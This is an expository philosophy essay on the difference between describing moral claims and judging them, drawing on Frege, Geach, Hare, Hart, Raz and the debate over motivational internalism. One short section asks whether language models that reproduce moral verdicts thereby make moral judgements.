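# Moral judgement and moral description: can a system that describes moral claims also judge them?

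## Describing a moral claim and judging it

A person can both describe a moral claim and judge it. To describe a claim is to say what it means, who holds it or what follows from it, and a speaker can do all of that without holding it. To judge is to take something to be right, wrong, good or bad oneself. A historian can explain the code of duelling in detail, including which insults called for a challenge, and still think duelling barbarous. Philosophers study the difference partly in logic and partly in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what kind of thing a moral judgement is. The difference became a practical matter when computer programs began to answer moral questions in fluent prose, because the prose alone does not show whether an answer describes or judges.

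### One case and six remarks

Take a nurse who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. The neighbour is not her patient, and nothing in her work gives her a reason to open the file. Someone who hears of it might say any of the following:

- "'Wrong' means that one ought not to do it."
- "The hospital's code forbids staff to open the files of patients they are not treating."
- "Most people think it was wrong."
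- "A utilitarian would conclude that it was wrong, because patients who fear prying tell their doctors less." (Utilitarians assess acts by their effect on everyone's welfare.)
- "If it was wrong, she should apologise."
- "It was wrong."

Only "It was wrong" judges what the nurse did. A speaker who thinks she did nothing wrong, because she told nobody and the neighbour never found out, can sincerely make all the other remarks. He speaks English, has read the code, has seen a poll, can follow a utilitarian's reasoning, and agrees that people owe an apology for wrongs of this sort. But he cannot add "It was wrong" without contradicting himself.

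Each of the other remarks still asserts something, about a word, a document, a population or a theory, and can be mistaken. The "if" remark even contains a "should". Whoever makes it accepts the moral view that a wrong of this kind calls for an apology, but leaves open whether the nurse did wrong. So a remark is a description only relative to a particular moral claim, the one it does not commit the speaker to.

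In conversation, describing a moral claim can be hard to tell apart from judging it. Suppose a colleague asks whether an act was wrong and the speaker replies "Most people think so". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a similar example, in which someone who is asked where John spends the summer answers "Somewhere in Canada". The hearer infers that he does not know where in Canada, although he has not said so. Philosophers call such a hint an implicature. The colleague may likewise infer that the speaker agrees with the majority, or that he would rather not give his own view. The speaker has asserted neither, and he can add "but I don't" without retracting anything. His remark gives an attributed view, which is a moral opinion reported as someone else's. Accepting the opinion as his own would have been endorsement.

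### Grasping, judging, asserting

The German logician Gottlob Frege (1918), in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), divided making a statement into three steps. Thinking is grasping a thought, judging is recognising the thought as true, and asserting is making that judgement known. By a "thought" he means what a sentence expresses when it can be true or false, not an event in somebody's head, and many people can grasp the same one. In a draft of 1897, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, he makes the point that matters most here: "We can think without making a judgement."

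Frege's evidence is the yes-or-no question. "Was it wrong?" and "It was wrong" contain the same thought, which the question combines with a request for an answer and the statement with an assertion. A person must grasp the thought to ask the question, so it must be possible to grasp a thought before judging it. Frege thinks that scientific advances usually begin with a question, followed by an investigation and finally the recognition that the answer is yes. Similarly, when a hospital committee discusses the nurse's case, all its members understand the claim that she did wrong, though some have not yet decided whether she did.

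The last two steps, judging and asserting, can also occur separately. A colleague who concludes that it was wrong and keeps quiet has judged without asserting. An actor can do the reverse, speaking the words of an assertion without making the judgement. Frege writes that stage thunder is only sham thunder and a stage assertion is only a sham assertion. The actor does not assert his lines, so he does not lie when he speaks one he believes false. An actress playing a hospital matron may say "It was wrong" and have no opinion on the matter. Adding "It is true that" would not turn her line into an assertion, since she could speak those words in the part too. Frege concludes that even when a sentence has the form of an assertion, we must still ask whether it contains one. In this report, a "verdict" is any output that has the form of a moral judgement, whether or not a judgement lies behind it.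 The matron's line and the committee's finding are both verdicts.

A person can judge, in this sense, and be wrong. On Frege's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, someone who judges mistakenly has still gone from entertaining a thought to accepting it as true. Two committee members who disagree about the nurse have both judged, though at most one of them is right. Whether a person makes moral judgements is therefore a separate question from how good those judgements are.

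Maria van der Schaar (2018), in *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent*, distinguishes making a judgement from attributing one. A logician can write "John judges that snow is white" as *Jab*, where *a* stands for John, *b* for the thought that snow is white, and *J* for the relation of judging. The formula states a fact about John but leaves out what he does when he takes snow to be white. Van der Schaar adds that whoever attributes the judgement still needs a sign that she herself is asserting *Jab*. In the nurse's case, a speaker who says that most people think it was wrong is making a judgement about people. Replacing "John" with "I" makes no difference on van der Schaar's reading, since a report on oneself is still a report. A patient might tell a therapist, with some surprise, "I seem to be someone who thinks such things wrong", and be describing his own attitudes.

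Frege built the scheme for sentences that can be true or false. He left out commands because a command has a sense but cannot be true or false. Some philosophers hold that "It was wrong" is closer to a command, or to an expression of feeling, than to a report of fact. If they are right, judging that the nurse did wrong must be something other than recognising a thought as true, and rival theories of moral judgement give different accounts of what it is. These philosophers can still agree with Frege that a person may understand or utter the sentence without judging.

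### The sentence inside the "if"

Someone who says "If it was wrong, she should apologise" uses the words "it was wrong" without asserting that it was wrong. The philosopher Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, generalised this as what he called the Frege point, that a thought may have the same content whether or not anyone assents to it. The word "if" removes the force of the assertion but leaves its content unchanged. Duarte d'Almeida (2016) notes in *Geach and Ascriptivism* that Geach had first used the argument five years earlier, in "Ascriptivism".

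The proof that the content stays the same lies in a simple inference:

1. If it was wrong, she should apologise.
2. It was wrong.
3. So she should apologise.

This argument is an instance of *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". It is valid only if "it was wrong" means the same in both premises. The speaker asserts those words in line 2 but not in line 1, so assertion cannot be part of their meaning.

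Geach aimed this at a theory, popular at the time, that calling an act bad condemns it rather than describes it. In his example, a father reasons with a child. Whenever it is bad to do something, the father argues, it is also bad to make your little brother do it. It is bad to torment the cat. So it is bad to make your little brother torment the cat. The word "bad" has to mean the same thing all four times. But the father condemns nothing in the first premise, because he has not yet named an act to condemn. So the meaning of "bad" cannot consist in the act of condemning.

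The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had resisted the idea that the same statement could be asserted in one place and unasserted in another. He argued that the clauses of an "if" sentence only specify possible statements and are not statements themselves. Geach replies that the puzzle comes from the word "statement". He speaks instead of propositions, forms of words put forward for consideration, which can be put forward without being asserted. Ryle also held that an "if" sentence is a licence to move from "p" to "q", not a premise. Geach answers that "It was wrong, therefore she should apologise" is not logically valid, and that no licence can make it valid. He is kinder to R. M. Hare, who classed moral judgements with commands as language that guides action, because Hare at least tried to explain how a condemnation could serve as a premise. But Geach finds no logic of commands in Hare that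 looks likely to handle the argument about the cat.

Geach allows that someone who asserts "Tormenting the cat is bad" may be condemning it, but he insists that the condemning comes with the asserting and not with the word "bad". This is the part of his argument that bears on description and judgement, and it holds even if some successor to the theory he attacked can meet the challenge about inference. Moral vocabulary is therefore no sign of moral judgement, even when "wrong" appears on every line of a text.

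Geach thinks that no other word in ordinary language regularly serves as a sign of assertion, which is why Frege had to invent a special symbol for it in his logic. A few phrases do carry an assertion. A speaker who says "The patients' representative pointed out that it was wrong" also asserts that it was wrong, whereas "maintained" would leave the speaker free to disagree. Similarly, someone who asks whether the nurse is aware of the fact that she did wrong asserts that she did, so a person who thinks her innocent cannot properly answer yes or no. Tone is a weaker clue. In "The nurse unfortunately read the file", the word "unfortunately" conveys a feeling, but in *Der Gedanke* Frege places such words outside what the sentence asserts.

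Geach presumes that when a sentence of the right grammatical form stands by itself between full stops in a work of non-fiction, the author probably means it as an assertion. He adds that circumstances can override this presumption. A lawyer may write "It was wrong" when she is speaking only from the standpoint of the hospital's code. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called this a detached statement. A cynic may use "wrong" merely for what other people call wrong, which is Hare's inverted-commas use.

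### What people hold to be right, and what is right

The same distinction separates descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe is right, from normative ethics, which studies what is right. An anthropologist who records a community's rules about privacy is doing descriptive ethics, as is a pollster who asks a thousand adults about the nurse. The remarks about the hospital's code and about most people belong to descriptive ethics, "It was wrong" belongs to normative ethics, and the remark about the word "wrong" belongs to metaethics. The utilitarian's conclusion is a mixed case because the theory is normative, but anyone who understands it can draw the conclusion, even if they reject the theory.

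Can any amount of descriptive ethics answer a question in normative ethics? The Scottish philosopher David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without ever explaining the step. He has since been associated with the view that "we cannot derive ought from is", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* puts it. Scholars disagree about how much he meant. In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Hsueh Qu reports that most take him either to rule out logical inference from "is" to "ought" or only to raise difficulties that one can overcome. Qu argues that Hume rules out inference of every kind.

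Even on the mildest of these readings, a perfect poll would establish only that everyone thinks the nurse did wrong. To conclude that she did wrong, one needs a further premise, for instance that whatever everyone thinks wrong is wrong, and accepting that premise already means taking a moral position. The poll may still be good evidence if people tend to be right about such things, but anyone who relies on it has judged that they do.

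### Language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside the program to improve its predictions. They then tune it, typically with sample answers and ratings of its own answers, until it responds to questions as an assistant would. The body of writing includes vast numbers of moral descriptions, in dictionaries, professional codes, opinion polls and ethics textbooks, and vast numbers of moral judgements, in sermons, newspaper columns, court opinions and online arguments. The model learns to predict the next word in the same way whether a text condemns something or reports that someone else condemned it. A user who asks such a system about the nurse can get all six remarks from it, including "It was wrong".

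The ability to describe moral claims may not bring with it the ability to judge them. On Frege's account, recognising a thought as true is a separate step from grasping it, however many thoughts one has grasped. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a reason to doubt that more description will lead to judgement. There is still some reason to think the two abilities go together, because someone who understands the word "wrong", knows the code and can follow the arguments on every side has grasped all the thoughts the case requires, and recognising one of them as true seems a small addition. Whether people or machines ever have one ability without the other is an empirical question.

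If an examiner asks "Do most people think it was wrong?", a correct yes describes their opinion. If she asks "Was it wrong?", a yes has the form of a judgement, but someone who knew only the majority's opinion could give the same answer by reporting that opinion and leaving out "most people think". An examiner who marks answers by whether they match the majority's opinion will give that report the same mark as a yes that was a judgement.

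## Stating a moral claim without endorsing it

A person who knows only what most people think can answer "Yes, it was wrong" without endorsing the claim. People do this for many reasons, usually without deceiving anyone. Four twentieth-century Oxford philosophers drew distinctions that help explain it. A. J. Ayer contrasted expressing a feeling with reporting one, R. M. Hare contrasted two uses of moral words, and H. L. A. Hart contrasted two attitudes to a rule. Joseph Raz described how a speaker can tell someone what to do from a point of view the speaker need not share.

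### Expressing a feeling and reporting it

According to Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" shows the speaker's disapproval, as a tone of horror or exclamation marks would. Showing disapproval makes no claim, so Ayer concludes that a moral judgement as such is neither true nor false.

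Showing a feeling differs from saying that one has it. A man can express boredom by his tone and gestures while talking about something else. If he says "I am bored", he makes a factual claim about himself, though saying it may also help to express his boredom. Ayer needs this distinction to separate his theory from subjectivism, the view that moral judgements describe the speaker, so that "It was wrong" means "I disapprove of it". If someone says "Tolerance is a virtue" and another person replies "You don't approve of it", a subjectivist has to treat the reply as a contradiction. Ayer does not, because on his theory the speaker has said nothing about his own feelings.

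One can keep this distinction and still hold that moral judgements are true or false. "It is raining" expresses a belief about the weather, "I believe it is raining" reports that belief, and both can be true. Similarly, "I disapprove of what the nurse did" reports the speaker's disapproval. He may be lying or mistaken about his own attitude, and his friends can check what he says against how he treats the nurse.

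Ayer also notes that "x is wrong" can state that a kind of conduct offends a particular society's moral sense. The sentence is then a sociological claim. He warns that people confuse this use with moral judgement because the words are the same.

### Moral words in inverted commas

Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), made more of this second use. He thought the main use of moral words is to prescribe, that is, to tell someone to do something. On this view, a person who agrees that he ought to do something but doesn't do it when the time comes must have agreed insincerely. But people also say "ought" without prescribing. In a passage quoted in Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Logic, Facts and Representation* (1993), Hare imagines someone saying "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos". The speaker may mean only that the visit is necessary to meet a standard accepted by people in general, or by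 people of some well-understood kind. Hare says that such a judgement has got into inverted commas and no longer implies "Go and call on them".

Hare thought that this happens when people's standards become so stable that they "ossify", and people go on applying them without evaluating anything. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it hard to understand how a judgement could gradually become more descriptive, since a speaker either tells someone to do something or tells him that something is the case. Perhaps the desire behind the judgement weakens until only a belief about the standard remains. Rønnow-Rasmussen also asks whether a speaker could use "ought" in inverted commas and still want the visit to take place. This seems possible, since a father who thinks the custom silly may want his son to call on the So-and-sos because they are rich.

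Hare distinguishes the inverted-commas use from lip service, in which a speaker praises something only because everyone else does. Lip service is still praise, though hollow. Hare also denies that "ought" is ambiguous, and instead calls it a "Janus-word", after the two-faced Roman god, because a speaker can stress one aspect of its meaning and neglect the other. Rønnow-Rasmussen would call it ambiguous. On either view, a hearer cannot tell from the word alone how it is being used.

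### Accepting a rule and observing that others accept it

In "The Foundations of a Legal System", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart contrasts "It is the law that…" with "In England they recognize as law … whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts". People naturally say "It is the law that…" when they are applying rules they accept, as an umpire does when he calls "Out". Hart calls this an internal statement. The remark about England is an external statement, which records that a group accepts certain rules. Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *The Grounds of Law*, describes the contrast as one between normative statements of law and factual statements about law.

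The same contrast applies outside the law. *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) gives the example of a rule that men must bare their heads in church. "You ought to take off your hat in church" is an internal statement, and "Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church" is an external one. Shapiro warns against confusing the internal point of view with the insider's. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes imagined a "bad man" who obeys the law only to escape punishment. This man is an insider, since he lives under the law, but he does not accept it, so his point of view is external.

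On Shapiro's reading, a person who accepts a rule intends to conform to it, criticises people who break it, does not object when others criticise them, and uses words such as "ought" in doing so. She need not think the rule morally right. Hart allows that people accept rules out of long-term self-interest, unreflecting tradition or the mere wish to do as others do, and that they may do so even when they realise a rule is morally objectionable. So an internal statement may not be a moral judgement. For example, a hospital manager who tells the nurse "You ought not to have opened that file" may accept the confidentiality rule only because breaches cost the hospital money.

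### Raz's detached statements

Some statements fit neither side of Hart's contrast. The survey article *Legal Statements* gives the example of "You cannot park here", said only to describe the rule and not to guide the driver. The speaker need not accept the rule, and he has not said that anyone else accepts it. Raz tried to explain this use of "normative language in describing the law" (quoted in Landay 2023) with the idea of a detached statement, in which the speaker says what ought to be done from a certain point of view without being committed to it. When the speaker does accept that point of view, Raz calls the statement committed.

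*Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) sets out Raz's best-known examples. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, Raz goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and tells him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz eats meat, and he neither thinks nor claims that the meat gives his friend a reason to refuse the dish. He is telling his friend what to do from a vegetarian's point of view, and the friend understands this. In *The Authority of Law*, an orthodox but ill-informed Jew asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in Rabbinical law, "What should I do?" The Catholic tells him, and both men know that this is not what the Catholic thinks his friend really ought to do.

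It is fairly clear that neither speaker is making a judgement of his own. The meat-eater can eat the dish a moment later without anyone calling him a hypocrite. If he had judged that eating it was wrong, his friend could fairly ask why he was eating it.

He is not reporting anybody's opinion either, though this is less obvious. The friend has no opinion about the dish, since he does not know what is in it, and other vegetarians have never heard of it. The Catholic's answer may likewise be correct even if the question is so unusual that no rabbi has considered it, or if most Orthodox Jews would get it wrong. Whether it is correct depends on what Rabbinical law requires, which an opinion poll would not settle. McBride notes that finding this out can involve difficult interpretation.

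The meat-eater's "should" resembles Hare's inverted-commas "ought", which also relies on a standard that other people accept. For Hare, this "ought" loses its prescriptive meaning and becomes a description. Raz instead holds, as *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* explains, that words such as "ought" mean the same in legal statements as in moral ones, and that the difference is in the speaker's commitment.

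### Five speakers

Suppose an anthropologist studies a people with strict rules of mourning. She could record only who wears white and for how long, which Hart calls the extreme external point of view. Kramer, in *H. L. A. Hart*, thinks a moderate external view is much more sensible, in which she also records that the people regard the practice as binding. If she writes "They hold that a widow must wear white for a year", she attributes a view to them. Her book may later say "A widow must wear white for a year", and readers will understand that she is still reporting their view. Now suppose a young widow who grew up abroad asks her for advice. The widow's husband disappeared at sea, and nobody in the village has met such a case. If the anthropologist works out from the code that the year runs from the day his boat sailed, and tells the widow so, she is making a detached statement rather than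 reporting a view, because the village has no opinion on the case.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would doubt that an outsider can do this well. According to Kramer, he held that an illuminating account of law must take the viewpoint of a committed participant and show the practice in its most appealing light. If the same is true of mourning codes, the anthropologist has to evaluate possible answers rather than just look one up. But she can evaluate which answer suits the code best while thinking the whole code unfair to widows.

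Raz treats a lawyer who tells a client that he ought to pay £80 in income tax as making a detached statement. An advocate arguing a brief is harder to classify. When she says in court that her client did nothing wrong, she wants the judge to agree, not just to learn how things look from somebody else's point of view. On Hare's account, she may be prescribing a decision even if she privately hopes to lose. Hare discusses a sadistic schoolmaster who orders his boys to keep silent in the hope that they will talk, so that he can beat them, and insists that the order is a real one. On Hart's account, she may well speak from the internal point of view, since she relies on the law's rules and criticises her opponents for ignoring them, and it makes no difference that she does so for a fee. But she may still think her client a scoundrel, and everyone in the courtroom knows that she would have argued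 the other side if it had hired her.

The actress who says "It was wrong" as the hospital matron asserts nothing, as Frege observed of actors in general. Hare regards the proscenium arch, the frame around a stage, as cancelling a speaker's commitment to what she says behind it. He had heard that actors who find a real fire backstage must use a word other than "Fire!", in case the audience takes it for part of the play. The actress uses "wrong" in its ordinary sense, so her line is not an inverted-commas use. It is not a detached statement either, because she is not informing anyone of what ought to be done. She cannot be mistaken about the nurse in the way the meat-eater is mistaken if he warns his friend off a dish that turns out to be lentils.

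An ethics lecturer explaining Kant might say, "You must not lie, even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding." If she adds "Kant held that", she attributes a view, and a student can check it in Kant's writings. The student might then ask about a case Kant never discussed, such as giving a false name to an online shop. If she reasons from Kant's principles and answers, "You must not do that either", she makes a detached statement, one that applies Kant's view without endorsing it. Ayer, who thought a strictly philosophical treatise on ethics should make no ethical pronouncements, sorted the contents of books on ethics into definitions of moral terms, descriptions of moral experience, exhortations and actual moral judgements. The lecturer's answer fits none of these, which suggests that his list is incomplete. She may also begin to agree with Kant partway through a sentence without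 changing her wording.

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "chaste" thick terms because they describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act "wrong" says little about what it was like, whereas someone who calls it "cruel" says that somebody suffered and blames whoever caused it. Flew (1964) discusses such words, including "infidel" and "apostate", in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, and observes that people who reject the values behind such a word usually find some way to signal it. Someone who sees no virtue in sexual restraint can speak of "what the order calls chastity".

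Flew applies the point to "promise". The philosopher John Searle had argued that if Jones says "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars" in normal circumstances, it follows that Jones ought to pay. Flew replies that one can say instead that Jones did what people who accept the institution call promising, and nothing follows from that about what he ought to do. Searle had anticipated this reply with the example of an anthropologist who uses "promise" only for what the Anglo-Saxons call promising. He answered that her argument differs from his and doesn't affect it, because he uses the word literally. Flew and Searle disagree about whether the literal word tacitly includes a value, but they agree that it implies an "ought" and that the anthropologist's version does not.

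Thick terms create a difficulty that "wrong" does not. A historian who writes "The guards were cruel to the prisoners" seems to be describing, and most readers share her evaluation so fully that they may not notice it. If she writes that a queen was chaste, readers may wonder whether she is praising the queen, because people disagree about the value of chastity.

### Are detached statements only conditionals?

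A detached statement may just be a conditional with the "if" clause left out, so that "You should not eat this" is short for "If you accept vegetarianism, you should not eat this." Anyone can assert a conditional without asserting its parts, so on this reading Raz would have discovered nothing new.

McBride shows that the obvious version of this idea fails. Let *I* stand for "you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism", *A* for the act that the Catholic expert recommends, and *O* for "you ought". The obvious version is

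*I* → *O*(*A*).

The Jewish friend intends to follow his religion, so by modus ponens he really ought to do the act. But an intention to follow a code cannot by itself create a duty. If it could, anyone who intended to be a serial killer would have a duty to murder several people. The Catholic would also be committed to a conclusion he does not accept.

McBride therefore places the whole conditional inside the "ought":

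*O*(*I* → *A*).

This means the friend should not have the intention and fail to act on it. He can comply by doing the act or by giving up the intention, so it does not follow that he ought to do the act. The would-be serial killer has the same two options, and he should give up the intention because of the rule against murder.

McBride thinks that this analysis explains detached statements rather than eliminating them. But the speaker still asserts an "ought", a demand that people's actions be consistent with their intentions, and McBride admits that philosophers have not conclusively shown why anyone should meet it. The analysis also fits some of Raz's cases badly. A client who has never intended to obey the tax law satisfies McBride's requirement without paying anything, even though the lawyer told him that he ought to pay £80. In any case, asserting either conditional does not amount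 to judging that the hearer ought to do the act. The objection therefore threatens Raz's claim to have found a separate kind of statement, but not the claim that people can say "you ought" without endorsing it.

Other critics reject the category itself. Duarte d'Almeida, whom McBride quotes, calls detached statements "either pointless or uninformative". A vegetarian already believes that he should not eat meat, so at the dinner party he learns only what is in the dish. McBride replies that learning this also tells him what his principles require, especially if the cook has disguised the meat. The Jewish friend learns more, since he does not know his own law. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* starts from a test of Hare's. It is odd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", and Hare thought it similarly odd to assert a moral "ought" and disown it. The meat-eater can disown his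 "should" without any oddity, so by this test it is not a moral "should". The paper argues that Raz's idea therefore falters. Landay draws on Wittgenstein to argue that Raz set out to solve a false problem. These disputes are about what "ought" means and how to classify its uses. Whatever their outcome, the friend at the dinner party has learned what he needed to know from a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat.

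### Does speaking from a code lead to holding it?

One might object that someone who speaks from a code for long enough ends up holding it. A lawyer who spends thirty years telling clients what they ought to do may become indignant when a neighbour cheats on his taxes. This is a prediction about people, so no definition can refute it, and it may often be true. But the opposite also happens if Hare is right that people with settled standards can keep applying them after they have stopped evaluating anything.

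If she now keeps the rules and criticises those who break them, she accepts the law in Hart's sense. But she can still think some of its rules unjust, and so may have made no moral judgement in their favour. Even if every expert were eventually converted, what she said on her first day at work would still have been detached. The objection gives us a reason to ask again after thirty years whether she still speaks in a detached way, rather than assume that she does.

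### Asking a further question

Raz points out that a fellow vegetarian could use the same words as the meat-eater, "You should not eat this", to say what he himself thinks ought to be done. The friend can tell which is meant because he knows what the speaker eats. A stranger who overheard the remark could find out by asking what the speaker would say if the friend had given up vegetarianism last week. The meat-eater would say "Then go ahead", but a vegetarian who thinks that eating meat is wrong would still object.

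We can test other codes in the same way. If a hospital's lawyer writes that the nurse did wrong, we can ask the lawyer whether the act would still have been wrong if the code had allowed it. If she says yes, that suggests she has judged the act herself. If she says no, she may have been speaking only for the code, or she may sincerely think it wrong to break any rule her employer makes. A second question could distinguish these possibilities, such as whether she blames people who break rules she considers foolish.

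She may still be speaking for the hospital when she answers, so at some point it helps to look at what she does, for instance whether she reads files that are none of her business. Hare (1963) thought that a person who wholeheartedly accepts a moral rule is likely to show it in how he lives as well as in what he says. But some people eat meat every day and believe that eating it is wrong.

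## What a judgement has that a description lacks

Someone who eats meat every day and says that eating it is wrong may hold that view and fail to live by it, or may only be repeating what other people say. Which of these is true depends on what a moral judgement has that a description lacks. Philosophers disagree about what that feature is, but each of their answers fits the same argument. Call the feature F:

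1. Nothing can make moral judgements unless it has F.
2. Something could be able to describe moral claims without having F.
3. So the ability to describe moral claims does not guarantee the ability to make moral judgements.

The argument is valid whatever F stands for, but its conclusion is modest. Being able to read music does not guarantee being able to sing, though many people can do both. Line 3 could likewise be true even if every describer anyone has met can also judge. Showing that a particular person or machine cannot judge would require separate evidence that it lacks F.

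Line 2 is harder to establish than it looks. The meat-eater who warns his vegetarian friend off a dish describes without judging, but he no doubt thinks that some things are wrong, so he can make moral judgements even though he makes none here. Line 2 requires that someone who lacks F altogether could still describe. Whether that is possible depends on what F is.

### Belief

Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, like beliefs about the weather. On this view, F is a belief with moral content. Someone who judges that the nurse did wrong believes something about the nurse, not only about what other people think of her.

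A cognitivist can deny that there are moral facts. J. L. Mackie was a cognitivist who thought that everyone who makes moral judgements is in error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains that, for Mackie, calling something good credits it with a property that would move anyone who grasped it, and nothing has such a property. The encyclopedia compares this with talk of unicorns, which expressed real beliefs even though there were no unicorns.

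An atheist who is an expert on Catholic theology can say what the Church counts as a sin without believing that anything is a sin. But nothing suggests that she is unable to form such beliefs, and she could convert without learning any more theology.

### Attitudes and norms

Ayer thought that "It was wrong" expresses a feeling. Later expressivists agreed that moral judgements express attitudes but described the attitudes more fully. Allan Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), holds that to think the nurse did wrong is, roughly, to accept norms that call for her to feel guilty and for others to resent her. Accepting a norm involves tending to follow it and to defend it in discussion, where others press the speaker to be consistent.

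Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from being in its grip. His example comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many kept giving the shocks while protesting that it was wrong. Gibbard thinks they accepted a norm against hurting people but were in the grip of a norm about doing what one is told. So a person's conduct on one occasion may be a poor guide to the norms she accepts.

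Simon Blackburn holds in *Ruling Passions* (1998) that valuing something is having a fairly settled attitude that one is disposed to stand by. He also argues that expressivists can say "It is true that she did wrong" and "I believe she did wrong", because these sentences add little to "She did wrong". So a speaker's use of "true" and "believe" cannot settle whether cognitivists or expressivists are right about the state of mind behind the words.

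The main argument for identifying moral judgements with attitudes starts from their connection with action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version by Russ Shafer-Landau, which runs roughly as follows:

- Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an action right has some motivation to act accordingly.
- Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce any state that does.
- So moral judgements are not beliefs.

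The claim about beliefs goes back to Hume, and its modern defenders appeal to "direction of fit". If I believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, I should give up the belief. If I want there to be milk in the fridge and find none, I have no reason to stop wanting it, and I may go to the shop. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world fit it. It is hard to see how one state of mind could do both.

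Critics have attacked both premises. John McDowell and others think that beliefs can motivate by themselves, so a person who sees a situation clearly enough needs no further desire to move her. Margaret Little argues that a single mental state might fit the world with respect to one proposition and change it with respect to another. It could be both a belief that some outcome ought to come about and a desire for that outcome. Peter Railton, Richard Boyd and David Brink accept that moral judgements are beliefs but deny that they necessarily motivate.

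If the argument works, a complete set of descriptive beliefs still leaves out the judgement. Someone could know everything about the nurse, the hospital's code, the polls and the moral theories, yet accept no norm that condemns her. That would make line 2 easy to defend. But the argument works only if sincere moral judgement requires motivation.

### Motivation

Suppose a man cannot decide whether to vote, and just before the polls close a friend convinces him that he morally ought to. The man says, "Well, with that problem off my mind, I'm off home to bed!" He explains that he knows he ought to vote but does not see why that gives him any motive to do it. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, thinks this would baffle the friend, because we usually test whether people really judge that they should do something by whether they are at all motivated to do it.

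Motivational internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having at least some motivation to do it, though a stronger desire may outweigh that motivation. Externalists reply that the connection is common but not necessary. On their view, moral judgements move most people because most people also have some suitable desire, such as sympathy for others or a wish to be moral.

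Unqualified internalism is very hard to believe. A severely depressed woman may know that she ought to answer a friend's letter and feel no inclination to do it. Lenman, in *The Externalist and the Amoralist*, says that internalism is false unless it allows that such conditions can defeat the motivation. To allow for such cases, Michael Smith defends what he calls the practicality requirement in *The Moral Problem* (1994), which holds that someone who judges it right to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. In *The Refined Moral Problem* (2023), he restates his view as the claim that the judgement motivates "ceteris paribus", other things being equal.

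Smith is also a cognitivist. In *The Moral Problem* he argues that believing an act is right means, roughly, believing that one would want oneself to do it if one were fully rational. A person who believes this but has no desire to do the act fails to be rational, because her desires don't fit her own belief. Smith hopes this account shows how moral judgements can be beliefs and still motivate people.

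In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) denies Smith's claim that what we have reason to do is what we would desire if we were fully rational. He also argues that Smith's defence of the practicality requirement fails. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now says that his earlier book was wrong about what makes our most basic desires open to rational criticism, and he looks for a better answer in the nature of agency.

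Smith's best-known argument for internalism concerns people who change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a woman who joins protests outside an abortion clinic until an opponent convinces her that abortion is permissible. We expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks that an externalist can explain this only by assuming that she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. He objects that good people care directly about fairness or about their friends' welfare, and that someone who cared about these things only because they were right would have what he calls "a fetish or moral vice".

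I think the replies to this at least show that changes of mind do not decide the matter. Copp suggests that a good person may be disposed to form a direct desire for whatever she comes to believe is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that a desire to be moral can exist alongside direct concern for others and even give rise to it. For example, someone might start visiting a lonely neighbour out of duty and continue because she has grown fond of him.

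### The amoralist

Brink's case against internalism, in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), rests on the amoralist, someone who recognises what morality requires but does not care. Moral philosophers have long tried to answer a sceptic who grants that some acts are wrong and asks why he should care. If internalism is true, this sceptic cannot exist, because anyone who does not care at all has not really granted that the acts are wrong. Brink thinks that we can imagine such a person and that internalism must therefore be false.

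Svavarsdóttir describes a man called Patrick who is good at moral argument and appears to accept its conclusions. He might say that people have a duty to help politically persecuted strangers. Yet he shows no sign of caring whether he himself does what he says people should do.

Hare would say that Patrick uses "duty" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call a duty. Brink replies that an amoralist can regard a demand as a genuine moral demand and not just a conventional one. Suppose Patrick's neighbours all think that refugees deserve nothing. Patrick argues that they are mistaken, wins the argument, and still does nothing to help. He cannot be reporting his neighbours' opinion, since he has just refuted it. An internalist could still say that he is speaking from the standpoint of a code he does not hold, as the Catholic expert on Rabbinical law does.

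Smith, by contrast, thinks the amoralist applies "right" and "wrong" to the correct acts but has not mastered the words, because they do not move him. He compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a device that detects how surfaces reflect light and signals the result through her skin. She calls tomatoes red and grass green as reliably as a sighted person, and the same properties of the surfaces explain why she does so. Many philosophers would still deny that she has fully mastered colour words, because mastery requires being able to have the right visual experiences in suitable conditions. In a remark Bromwich quotes, Smith says the best one can say of amoralists is that they "try to make moral judgements but fail".

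Smith would be assuming what he needs to prove if he argued that motivation is part of mastering "wrong" and that Patrick therefore has not mastered it, because externalists deny the first claim. But he can still use the case of the blind woman to question whether Patrick's reliable use of moral words shows that he understands them, as externalists infer. Bromwich defends internalism in a similar way. She grants that Patrick applies "right" to the acts that other people call right, but denies that this is enough for a genuine moral judgement.

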